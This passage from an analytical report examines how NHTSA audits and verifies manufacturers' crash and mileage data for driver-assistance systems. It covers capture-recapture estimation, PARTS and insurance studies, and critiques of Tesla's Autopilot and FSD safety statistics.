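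In the GM case, ODI had independent evidence but missed its significance. In 2007 GM gave the office a state trooper's report that identified the ignition switch as a possible reason why air bags had not opened in a fatal crash. Two ODI employees reviewed the report without noting the link, and officials later said they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy.

By November 2016 NHTSA had carried out 12 of the audit's 17 recommendations, according to a letter from the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) to the Senate. ODI staff now had to compare early warning reports with other safety data every quarter, and NHTSA had procedures for reviewing how manufacturers compiled the reports. Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the quality of early warning data and the statistics ODI applied to them. NHTSA had concluded that the data could not support a test for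 telling a real pattern from chance.

The inspector general closed a recommendation when NHTSA showed that it had taken the agreed action, which was often to adopt a procedure. The closure does not show how well the procedure worked. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that ODI had written a training plan after an earlier audit but had not carried it out. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) also found that NHTSA's controls for verifying what manufacturers told it about recalls were inadequate.

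The most recent of these audits, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), concerns ODI's own work. Of 35 investigations sampled, 33 missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. The reasons staff and managers gave included a surge in correspondence, waits for answers from outside parties, and the priority given to cooperative relationships with manufacturers.

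ODI's files lacked required documents in 22 of 24 investigations from those two years. This makes mistakes harder to find, because a second analyst can't retrace a decision if the evidence for it is missing.

### Who is left to do the checking

ODI's investigative divisions and two supporting divisions grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the office opened about as many defect investigations a year as before. NHTSA as a whole had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

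The agency then shrank quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) puts the agency's staff at 554 in January 2026, down 30 percent from a peak of 790 in 2024. Burnett, writing in Automotive World, cites congressional data showing that staff fell from 772 to 555 as employees accepted financial incentives to leave.

When the first cuts came in February 2025, a NHTSA spokesman said the agency was still considerably larger than it had been four years earlier. Most of the departures came later, and the staff is now well below the 675 it had in 2023. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025).

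These totals do not show how many people ODI lost, or how many of them could read a vehicle log. According to an article carried by TechYes, the Financial Times reported that many of the roughly 30 people dismissed in February 2025 worked in a unit that assesses the risks of self-driving cars. One of them said the dismissals could weaken NHTSA's understanding of the technology.

ODI is still opening investigations. *Open for Business*, a review by the law firm Sidley, counts 28 new ones from mid-March through November 2025, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024. But the number opened is a poor measure of the quality of the work that follows. Staff can open an investigation based on a few complaints, but they may then have to make sense of months of mileage data, video and software logs submitted in response to requests like those NHTSA has sent Tesla about FSD.

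### Matching the checks to the failures

The table sets out which checks would help against dishonesty and which against honest mistakes.

| Check | Concealed or false data | Honest error | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare reports with police, insurance, court and complaint records | Finds crashes the company hid | Finds crashes its software missed | Crashes in which only the company knows the system was on |
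| Read raw logs instead of summaries | Exposes misleading descriptions | Exposes wrongly classified crashes | Logs that someone altered consistently |
| Choose crashes at random, without warning | Stops the company from picking favorable examples | Gives an error rate for the whole file | Rare omissions, if the sample is small |
| Protect and reward whistleblowers | Can reveal what people knew | Can reveal faults that staff have noticed | A deception that few people know about |
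| Publish crash counts and mileage | Helps only if the figures are implausible | Lets outsiders repeat the calculation | False but plausible figures |
| Count missing values | Shows where to look | Exposes blanks treated as zeros | Crashes that have no row in the file |
| Give a confidence interval | None | Shows whether chance could explain the result | Every kind of bias |
| Calculate sensitivity bounds | Shows how much someone would have to hide | Shows how far the gaps could move the result | Problems nobody thought to include |
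| Have a second analyst or an outsider repeat the work | None, if both use the same false file | Finds bad formulas and assumptions | False input data |

Comparing reports with outside records, examining raw logs and random sampling can each reveal fraud or error before anyone knows which it is. If NHTSA finds an unreported crash in a police file, it still has to ask when the manufacturer learned of the crash and who decided what to do, as it has asked Tesla in its audit query.

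Police reports rarely record whether a driver-assistance system was on, so NHTSA can't rely on them to identify Autopilot crashes. It could instead list serious crashes of a particular model from police and insurance records, then require the manufacturer to produce the logs for each one. A company that wanted to hide a crash would then have to give a false answer about a particular car instead of staying silent, and the driver, a passenger or data from the event data recorder might contradict it.

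Checking every crash this way would take a lot of work, but a sample can be enough. Suppose a company has failed to report 10 percent of the crashes it should have. If NHTSA draws 30 reportable crashes at random from outside records, it has a 96 percent chance of including at least one the company left out. If the company left out only 2 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent, and NHTSA would need 149 crashes to raise it to 95 percent. The sample has to come from outside records, because a sample of the company's own reports can't contain an unreported crash. The company also must not know in advance which crashes NHTSA will choose, or it could report those and leave out the rest.

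Raw logs would have exposed an omission like Cruise's sooner. After a driver-assistance crash, investigators can use them to check whether the manufacturer's description leaves out a late warning or a turn the software made. But investigators can't always read the logs themselves, and in several NTSB investigations the manufacturer had to decode the data. A company that altered a log consistently could also avoid detection if no outside video or recorder contradicted it.

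Whistleblowers can reveal things that comparing records would not, including whether an omission was deliberate. Federal law lets NHTSA pay them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a case that brings in more than $1 million. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported safety defects in the company's engines. But few people will know about some deceptions, and those who do may be the ones responsible.

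False mileage would be the hardest to catch, because odometers do not record miles driven with FSD on separately. NHTSA could ask some owners to let it install independent recorders in their cars, then compare the recorded mileage with the manufacturer's figures for the same cars. If the manufacturer did not know which cars had recorders, it would risk being caught whenever it falsified a car's mileage. NHTSA would also need to add up the individual records, because a company could keep accurate figures for each car and falsify only the total.

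### Cheap ways to catch mistakes

NHTSA could run most of the checks for honest error at very little cost. In 2017, it could have published a count of the cars with no mileage before Autosteer. That would have alerted readers to a problem without a lawsuit and without Tesla having to reveal any individual car's record.

A confidence interval would not have helped in that case, because chance was not the problem. It is more useful when the numbers are small. Severe crashes are so rare, Lin and colleagues note, that it can take hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in safety. A company that announces zero deaths over a few million miles may be reporting accurate data that provide almost no evidence about safety.

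Sensitivity bounds show how much a result could change if the missing data took their least favorable plausible values. They can't detect fraud, but they can help identify which conclusions fraud could change. It makes sense for a limited staff to start with conclusions that a few hidden crashes could overturn, such as the one in the sudden-braking case.

A second analyst should start from the original file without seeing the first analyst's spreadsheet, because someone who only reviews the finished calculation may accept an error in how it treats blank cells. NHTSA's 2017 report had a reviewer as well as an investigator, but it was still published with this error.

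### Estimating the crashes that nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists of crashes can sometimes help estimate how many are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are already marked.

Take a hypothetical example. A manufacturer reports 80 crashes with its system on. Investigators, working separately from police files, lawsuits and owners' complaints, find 50 such crashes in the same period. Forty crashes are on both lists. The manufacturer therefore reported 40 of the 50 that the investigators found, or 80 percent. If it also reported 80 percent of all crashes, its 80 reports imply a total of 100:

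**Estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100**

Together, the two lists contain 90 different crashes, so about ten are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about ten in either direction.

The calculation works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a crash neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Real crash lists rarely meet this condition. A severe crash is more likely to set off an airbag, which alerts the manufacturer, and to lead to a police response and a lawsuit. The hypothetical figures below have the same totals as before, but the true number of crashes is 140.

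| Crashes | True number | Manufacturer's list | Investigators' list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 50 | 35 | 35 | 50 |
| Minor | 90 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| All, calculated together | 140 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 100 |

The combined estimate misses 40 crashes because most of the crashes on both lists are severe, which makes the manufacturer's list look more complete than it is. Estimating severe and minor crashes separately gives the right answer here because the lists are independent within each group. With real data, an analyst would also have to consider location, vehicle age and anything else that affects both lists.

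Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If investigators looked mainly in rural areas with poor phone coverage, where cars often fail to transmit, the overlap would be unusually small and the manufacturer would seem to have missed more crashes than it had. Failing to match shared crashes also raises the estimate. If investigators recognized only 35 of the 40 shared crashes, the estimate in the first example would rise from 100 to 114.

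ODI's figures from the Autopilot investigation show how easily the method could mislead. Tesla's answers covered 259 of the 467 relevant crashes, while Order reports and media stories covered 421. Between 213 and 225 crashes must have been in both groups, depending on how many appeared only in owners' complaints. The formula gives a total of about 485 to 512, which would mean ODI had found more than 90 percent of the crashes. But Tesla supplied the first group and wrote many of the reports in the second, so a crash Tesla never detected would probably be missing from both.

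A manufacturer could defeat capture-recapture by reporting every crash that outsiders might discover and hiding the rest. In the first example, all 50 of the investigators' crashes would then appear among the manufacturer's 80, and the estimated total would be 80. The manufacturer's reports would look complete even if it had hidden another 60 crashes.

### What confidentiality stops people from checking

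Under the Standing General Order, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was within the system's approved operating area. Tesla routinely has all three redacted. To keep documents it supplies in an investigation confidential, a company must send NHTSA a complete copy and a redacted one for the public, along with a certificate and its reasons for secrecy.

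NHTSA sees the full text, so the redactions mainly prevent outsiders from replicating its analysis. Outside replication is one of the better ways to catch the agency's own mistakes.

Electrek's attempts to match the reports to news stories show how much the public files leave out. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four were fatal and had never been publicly linked to Autopilot or FSD. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three.

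Like the other raw counts, the record total does not show that the systems have become more dangerous.

Two of the fatal crashes that Electrek matched show why the descriptions matter. On October 6, 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and a truck hit it. On October 31, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla reported a speed of zero for both cars and listed a driver-assistance system as verified to have been engaged, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

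The software may have stopped the cars by mistake or because the drivers had become unresponsive. The cars may also have stopped for another reason, such as a mechanical fault. Tesla's descriptions might include the reason, but they are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether the crashes are evidence of a defect. NHTSA can read the descriptions and ask for the logs.

Electrek's matches can't serve as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate, because Electrek starts from crashes that Tesla reported. Every match is already on Tesla's list, so the overlap would be complete no matter how many crashes Tesla had missed. To look for missing reports, reporters would have to start with local news and court records, establish by some other means that Autopilot or FSD was on, and then search NHTSA's files.

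Tesla has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A rival that could see the software version involved in every crash might learn which releases had problems and how quickly Tesla fixed them. A crash description could also reveal a driver's medical condition or help identify someone who was not at fault.

Other large carmakers leave their crash descriptions public, so it's hard to believe that every Tesla description contains a trade secret. The case for confidentiality is strongest for the software version, but outsiders would need it to check whether an update reduced crashes. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold a whole description when NHTSA could remove the personal details. In a fatal crash, a reporter may be able to identify the driver from the date and city anyway.

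Secrecy also affects decisions outside the United States. Popa reported that the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. If only officials may read the review, other European governments can't invite independent researchers to test its reasoning.

NHTSA could allow more checking without publishing everything. It could release the totals and the number of missing values behind any crash rate it publishes. It could also let outside statisticians examine the original records under a confidentiality agreement, as long as they were free to publish their conclusions, including unfavorable ones. Neither measure would reveal to competitors how Tesla's software works.

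### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from universities, insurers and industry drew up the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist in 2024 to improve studies that use past crashes to judge automated vehicles. It has 15 recommendations on the validity, transparency and interpretation of these studies.

According to Lin and colleagues, crash counts and mileage should cover the same kind of driving under the checklist's data criteria. An analyst who counts crashes with airbag deployments on city streets, for example, needs the number of miles driven on city streets and a comparison group whose crashes meet the same definition. The study should also account for location, road type, driving conditions and the situations in which the company allows the system to operate.

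Under the recommendations on transparency and interpretation, the authors should explain their data and methods clearly enough for readers to judge the work, and should not claim more than their comparison supports.

NHTSA's 2017 calculation would have failed the checklist because its crash counts and mileage did not match. Tesla's claim that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver would also have failed, because it used different definitions of a crash for FSD and for human drivers.

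The checklist would not catch a company that falsified its records. An analyst could define every crash properly, match every road type and disclose every method, and still get the wrong answer because the mileage was false. A regulator would therefore also need to check the original data, for example by random sampling.

The checklist is meant for vehicles that drive themselves, so a study applying it to Level 2 systems would have to decide how long after the driver takes over to keep attributing a crash to the system, and then apply the same rule to the mileage. It would also have to compare driving with the system on to manual driving in similar traffic, which requires far more detailed data than the manufacturer's total mileage.

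## Do data from other sources support the same conclusions?

Police reports and insurance claims provide strong evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but little evidence that Level 2 systems do. They can't confirm or refute much of what NHTSA has concluded about Autopilot, because police and insurers seldom know whether a driver-assistance system was on. Tesla usually knows, and its figures make FSD look several times safer than ordinary driving, but much of that advantage comes from how Tesla makes the comparison.

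### Matching cars to police reports

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) has one of the largest collections of crash data that no single manufacturer controls. Its members are NHTSA and eleven carmakers, but not Tesla. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs the partnership and analyzes the data.

For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine of the carmakers listed the safety features they had installed in each of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE looked for the same vehicle identification numbers in police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million matches. The police reports supplied the crash types and injuries, while the carmakers supplied only facts about the vehicles, such as their equipment. Falsifying those facts would be risky because anyone with the car can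 check them.

This study had no mileage data, so it used quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses crashes the feature should not affect to estimate how much a group of cars is on the road. For emergency braking, MITRE compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind.

Suppose two groups of cars are each hit from behind 1,000 times. The group with emergency braking hits the vehicle ahead 400 times, and the group without it does so 800 times. The ratios of front-end to rear-end hits are 0.4 and 0.8, so the feature appears to prevent half of the crashes into the vehicle ahead. MITRE also used a regression to adjust for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit, the model year and other factors.

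The table shows the estimated reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. For pedestrian braking, the first column of results covers only crashes with a possible injury or worse.

| Feature | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% (49 to 50) | 55% (54 to 57) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% (4 to 13) | 8% (2 to 13) |
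| Lane departure warning only | Running off the road | 2% (−1 to 5) | 5% (−1 to 9) |
| Warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5% (3 to 7) | 9% (5 to 13) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | Running off the road | 4% (1 to 7) | 11% (5 to 16) |

Emergency braking also reduced fatal and serious crashes by 42 percent, and it worked better in newer cars. The reduction in all crashes rose from 45.5 percent in model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent in 2021 to 2023. (The report's summary gives slightly different figures, 44 and 53 percent.)

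Adding lane centering, the steering part of a Level 2 system, to lane keeping made no clear difference. Only cars with all three lane features had a statistically significant drop in fatal and serious road departures. The drop was 12 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 21 percent.

The method also works better for emergency braking than for steering features. Cars tend to run off the road on fast rural roads and to be hit from behind in traffic. If people who buy lane centering do more of their driving in the countryside, their cars will have a higher ratio of run-off-road crashes to rear impacts, whether or not the feature works.

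Other research supports the conclusions about braking more than those about steering. The civil engineer Noah Goodall (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates*, cites studies that found automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 45 to 50 percent and forward collision alerts alone reduced them by 16 percent. One of these studies found that lane departure warnings reduced relevant crashes by only 3 percent, close to PARTS's result, but that lane keeping reduced them by 30 percent, about six times PARTS's estimate.

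### Checking the method against odometers

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested whether counting rear-end crashes is an adequate substitute for mileage data. Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, some from dealer visits and some sent by the cars. About 280,000 of these vehicles had crashed.

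MITRE estimated that emergency braking reduced crashes by 50 percent when it used mileage and by 48 percent when it used quasi-induced exposure. For lane systems, the estimated reductions were 13 and 15 percent, but the interval for the mileage estimate, from a 25 percent increase to a 40 percent reduction, is too wide to make the comparison much of a test.

As in NHTSA's 2017 calculation, the odometer readings were not taken on the dates needed. MITRE estimated the missing mileage from the readings on either side and discarded vehicles with too little data. It tested these estimates by hiding some known readings and predicting them. The errors were generally below 500 miles, even when the nearest reading was two years away.

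The mileage data also offer some evidence on whether unnecessary braking causes collisions. If it often did, cars with emergency braking would probably be hit from behind more often than cars without it. PARTS found that they were hit about 6 percent less often per mile, though a more cautious version of the analysis was also consistent with no difference. This is mildly reassuring about emergency braking in general, but it is weak evidence about NHTSA's sudden-braking case, which concerned cruise control in Teslas. An average over many models could also hide a problem in one of them.

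### Where the features do less well

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looked for conditions in which cars with these features are involved in crashes more often than expected. For emergency braking, it identified older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces.

On dry roads, 21 percent of the cars that hit the vehicle ahead had emergency braking, compared with 38 percent of those hit from behind. On ice or frost, the shares were 31 and 36 percent. Applying the ratio method to these shares suggests that emergency braking prevents about 58 percent of such crashes on dry roads but only 22 percent on ice or frost. Both figures are rough and probably too high, because they are not adjusted for cars with emergency braking being newer.

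PARTS did not estimate effectiveness in this report, and it warns that the patterns do not establish causes. For example, cars with pedestrian braking made up 29 percent of those that hit someone aged 15 to 19, compared with about 25 percent for all ages, and PARTS could not explain why. Teenagers may step into the road with less warning, or the result may be unrelated to the braking system.

This work is not fully independent, because employees of NHTSA and Toyota co-chair the partnership's board and MITRE does its analysis at the partners' direction. All the carmakers would like their safety features to look effective. But they also published weak results for pedestrian braking and lane centering, which is some evidence that they do not withhold disappointing findings.

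A bigger drawback is that PARTS hides which company made which car. It requires models from at least three manufacturers in each vehicle segment, so that nobody can identify a single company's results. This makes carmakers more willing to share data, but the published results can't reveal a defect in one company's system.

### Equipped does not mean switched on

PARTS data show whether a car left the factory with a feature, but not whether the feature was on when the car crashed. This matters little for emergency braking, because most drivers leave it on. Goodall cites a survey of cars brought to dealers around Washington, D.C., in which emergency braking was on in 93 percent of the cars that had it, while lane departure prevention was on in 8 percent.

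A Level 2 system works only when the driver turns it on. If it prevented 40 percent of the relevant crashes while on, but drivers used it for a tenth of the driving in which those crashes happen, cars with the system would have 4 percent fewer of those crashes. A system that was always on and prevented 4 percent of them would produce the same result. PARTS's estimate for cars with lane centering is compatible with either explanation.

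Texas crash records include automation levels, but officers appear to miss most of the vehicles that have automation. According to Goodall, they recorded it for only 4,645 vehicles from March 2023 to July 2024, or 0.23 percent of the vehicles in crashes. He estimates that 16 percent of American vehicles had adaptive cruise control in 2022, which on its own counts as Level 1. If the share was similar among vehicles in Texas crashes, officers recorded automation for about one in 70 of the vehicles that had it. Of the 4,645 vehicles, they classed only about 500 as Level 2 and gave no level for nearly half.

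Some of the automation levels in crash records look doubtful. *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025) includes about 156 cases labeled "advanced automation", and 31 percent of them happened in rural areas, although driverless taxis operate mainly in cities.

Definitions vary too. Pennsylvania's crash form has an option for partial automation, but it covers any assistance that was available at the time, including blind spot detection. Even a correctly completed form therefore doesn't show whether the car was steering itself.

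Without the manufacturer's data, an outside researcher can find out how often cars with a Level 2 system crash, but not how often they crash while it is on. Even finding out which cars have the system is hard without the manufacturer's help, because a vehicle identification number does not show which driver-assistance features a car has.

### What insurance claims show

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), collects claims from companies that write about 85 percent of private car insurance in the US. Its data include where the owner keeps the car and the insured driver's age and other details, but little about how each crash happened (HLDI, 2019). HLDI too relies on carmakers to identify which cars have a feature.

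CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018) describes a 2018 HLDI study that compared insurance claims for Model S cars from 2014 to 2016, which had Tesla's first set of sensors, with claims for cars from 2012 to 2014, which had none. The cars with sensors had fewer claims for injuries to other people and damage to their property. HLDI then compared claims before and after Tesla enabled Autopilot, to separate Autopilot's effect from that of the other safety features.

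After Tesla enabled Autopilot, claims for damage to the insured Tesla fell by 13 percent, and no other type of claim changed significantly. HLDI did not know which software version each car was running. NHTSA had reported a fall three times as large for Autosteer the year before, but it counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed. If Autopilot had prevented many collisions with other vehicles, the owners of those vehicles would probably have filed fewer claims too. Autopilot may instead have prevented crashes that involved only the Tesla, or something else that changed over time may explain part of the 13 percent.

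Matt Moore, a senior vice president at HLDI, told reporters that HLDI could not determine Autopilot's effect without knowing how many Teslas had it and how often drivers used it (Electrek, 2018). Only Tesla could supply the data on how often drivers used it.

Later work on other manufacturers' cars found even less benefit from partial automation, another name for Level 2 systems. Automotive Fleet reports that HLDI studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and found that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for cars with forward collision warning and emergency braking. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, added a measurable benefit. HLDI had earlier suggested that ProPILOT might reduce losses by encouraging drivers to use cruise control more.

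Insurance claims don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so HLDI's analysis included many crashes on residential streets, where drivers would probably have had the system off. This could hide a benefit on highways. In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) addressed the problem by adding police reports, which give the type of road. She studied the same Rogues and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and checked whether there were fewer rear-end and lane departure crashes on the highways the systems were designed for.

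IIHS (2024) concluded from this research that partial automation in these cars provided no additional safety benefit. Its president, David Harkey, compared the technology to "power windows or heated seats". That fits the evidence on these cars, but they are seven to 13 model years old, and their systems did much less than FSD does now. The studies also looked only at whether a car had the system, so they could miss a moderate benefit if owners seldom used it.

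This evidence is consistent with NHTSA's finding that Autopilot had a defect, which did not depend on the total number of crashes. But it does not confirm the finding, because neither HLDI nor PARTS can identify the crashes in which a driver relied on Autopilot and failed to notice a hazard.

### Tesla's quarterly reports and Goodall's corrections

Tesla, which has the information that insurers lack, began publishing quarterly crash rates in 2018. Its reports compared crash rates for Teslas driven on Autopilot with those for Teslas driven manually. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) calls these reports the only national source of crash rates for Level 2 systems.

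Until November 2022, drivers used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways. Suppose that manually driven Teslas have 0.4 crashes per million miles on freeways and 1.0 on other roads, and that 30 percent of manual miles are on freeways. Manual driving then averages 0.82 crashes per million miles. If Autopilot has no effect, its rate on freeways will also be 0.4, and it will appear to cut crashes by about half.

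Goodall adjusted Tesla's crash figures for road type and for differences between drivers. Tesla's quarterly reports gave only overall averages, so for road type he used crash rates from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers record everyday driving with instruments in volunteers' cars. This adjustment is better than none, but the rates come from other cars and drivers.

He also found something odd in Tesla's figures. Tesla originally divided manual driving into miles with and without its active safety features, such as emergency braking, but in January 2023 it merged the two groups and revised its past results. Tesla said it had found duplicated crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no airbag or similar restraint had deployed.

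The merged rate should lie between the two original ones, and closer to the rate for driving with safety features, because emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them, but the merged rate was 101.6. The revision also cut Autopilot's own rate from 23.9 to 21.6. Before the revision, Autopilot had 51 percent fewer crashes per mile than manual driving in a Tesla with its safety features on. Afterward, the only available comparison was with the merged rate, which showed 79 percent fewer.

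In eight of the 11 quarters that Goodall could compare, the merged rate was higher than both original rates. An average of two rates can't be higher than both, so Tesla must have changed the underlying crash or mileage figures as well.

Goodall considered whether Tesla counted a mile as "with" safety features only when every feature was working, but that would be impossible because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40. Tesla might have used some other classification or left out part of the driving with safety features on. Goodall did not claim to know which, and the figures do not show that anyone falsified them. Still, a published comparison can change drastically without outsiders being able to find out why.

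### Tesla's claims for FSD in 2026

Tesla changed its method again in November 2025 by removing Autopilot, whose miles were mostly on highways, from its figures for FSD. This made the comparison fairer and reduced Tesla's claim from ten times safer than the average driver to seven times safer, according to Carrier Management. The following figures come from Electrek and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

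| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |

Teslas that people drive manually, with the safety features on, appear 3.3 times safer than the average American driver. FSD adds a further factor of 2.4, which makes it appear eight times safer overall. The factor of 3.3 has nothing to do with FSD, and most or all of it could come from the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes, which had inflated Tesla's earlier claim about threefold.

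The US average also depends partly on Tesla's own data. Tesla takes the overall rate from government data, but those data have no comparable breakdown for highways and other roads, so Tesla applies the proportions it finds among its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in the same way. If Tesla's records miss some minor collisions in manual driving, its estimate of the national rate will also be too low.

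Tesla points out that its benchmark may also be unfair to FSD, because many crashes go unreported to the police. This is true, though underreporting probably matters more for minor collisions than for those that require towing.

The comparison with manually driven Teslas, now separated by road type, is much better. Tesla reports that in North America in 2025, FSD had 69 percent fewer major collisions than manual driving with active safety features on arterial roads, 50 percent fewer on urban collector roads and 40 percent fewer on local streets. Customers drove nearly two billion miles on FSD that year, including over 700 million off highways.

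Comparing crash rates on the same type of road doesn't account for differences in weather, time of day and route difficulty, as Tesla acknowledges. Suppose a fifth of the miles on local streets are difficult and have four times the crash rate of the rest. If drivers used FSD only on the easy miles, and manual driving covered both kinds, FSD would show 38 percent fewer crashes without being any safer, close to the 40 percent Tesla reports for local streets. To explain the 69 percent reduction on arterial roads this way, the difficult miles would need about 12 times the crash rate of the others, which is harder to believe.

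These figures also describe FSD together with a human who can take over, so they can't show how safely the software drives alone.

Tesla has since added data from about 70,000 customers in five European countries, collected between April and August 2026. EVWire reports that FSD's estimated advantage there fell from 5.2 times to 4.1 times as more data came in. Early estimates based on few crashes often change like this, and the 4.1 figure may change too.

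Tesla publishes some results that count against it. Its Autopilot crash rate worsened for a third straight quarter in 2025 (Nedelea, 2025, *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*). Tesla would be unlikely to report this if it were inventing its figures.

According to The Verge Today, Goodall said FSD seemed on the surface to be performing fairly well in the November 2025 report, but he had "very little faith in these numbers" because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions. His distrust isn't evidence that the new figures are wrong. But without Tesla's crash records, he can't repeat the comparison with the same drivers, roads and times of day, which would do more to settle the question than totals from another billion miles.
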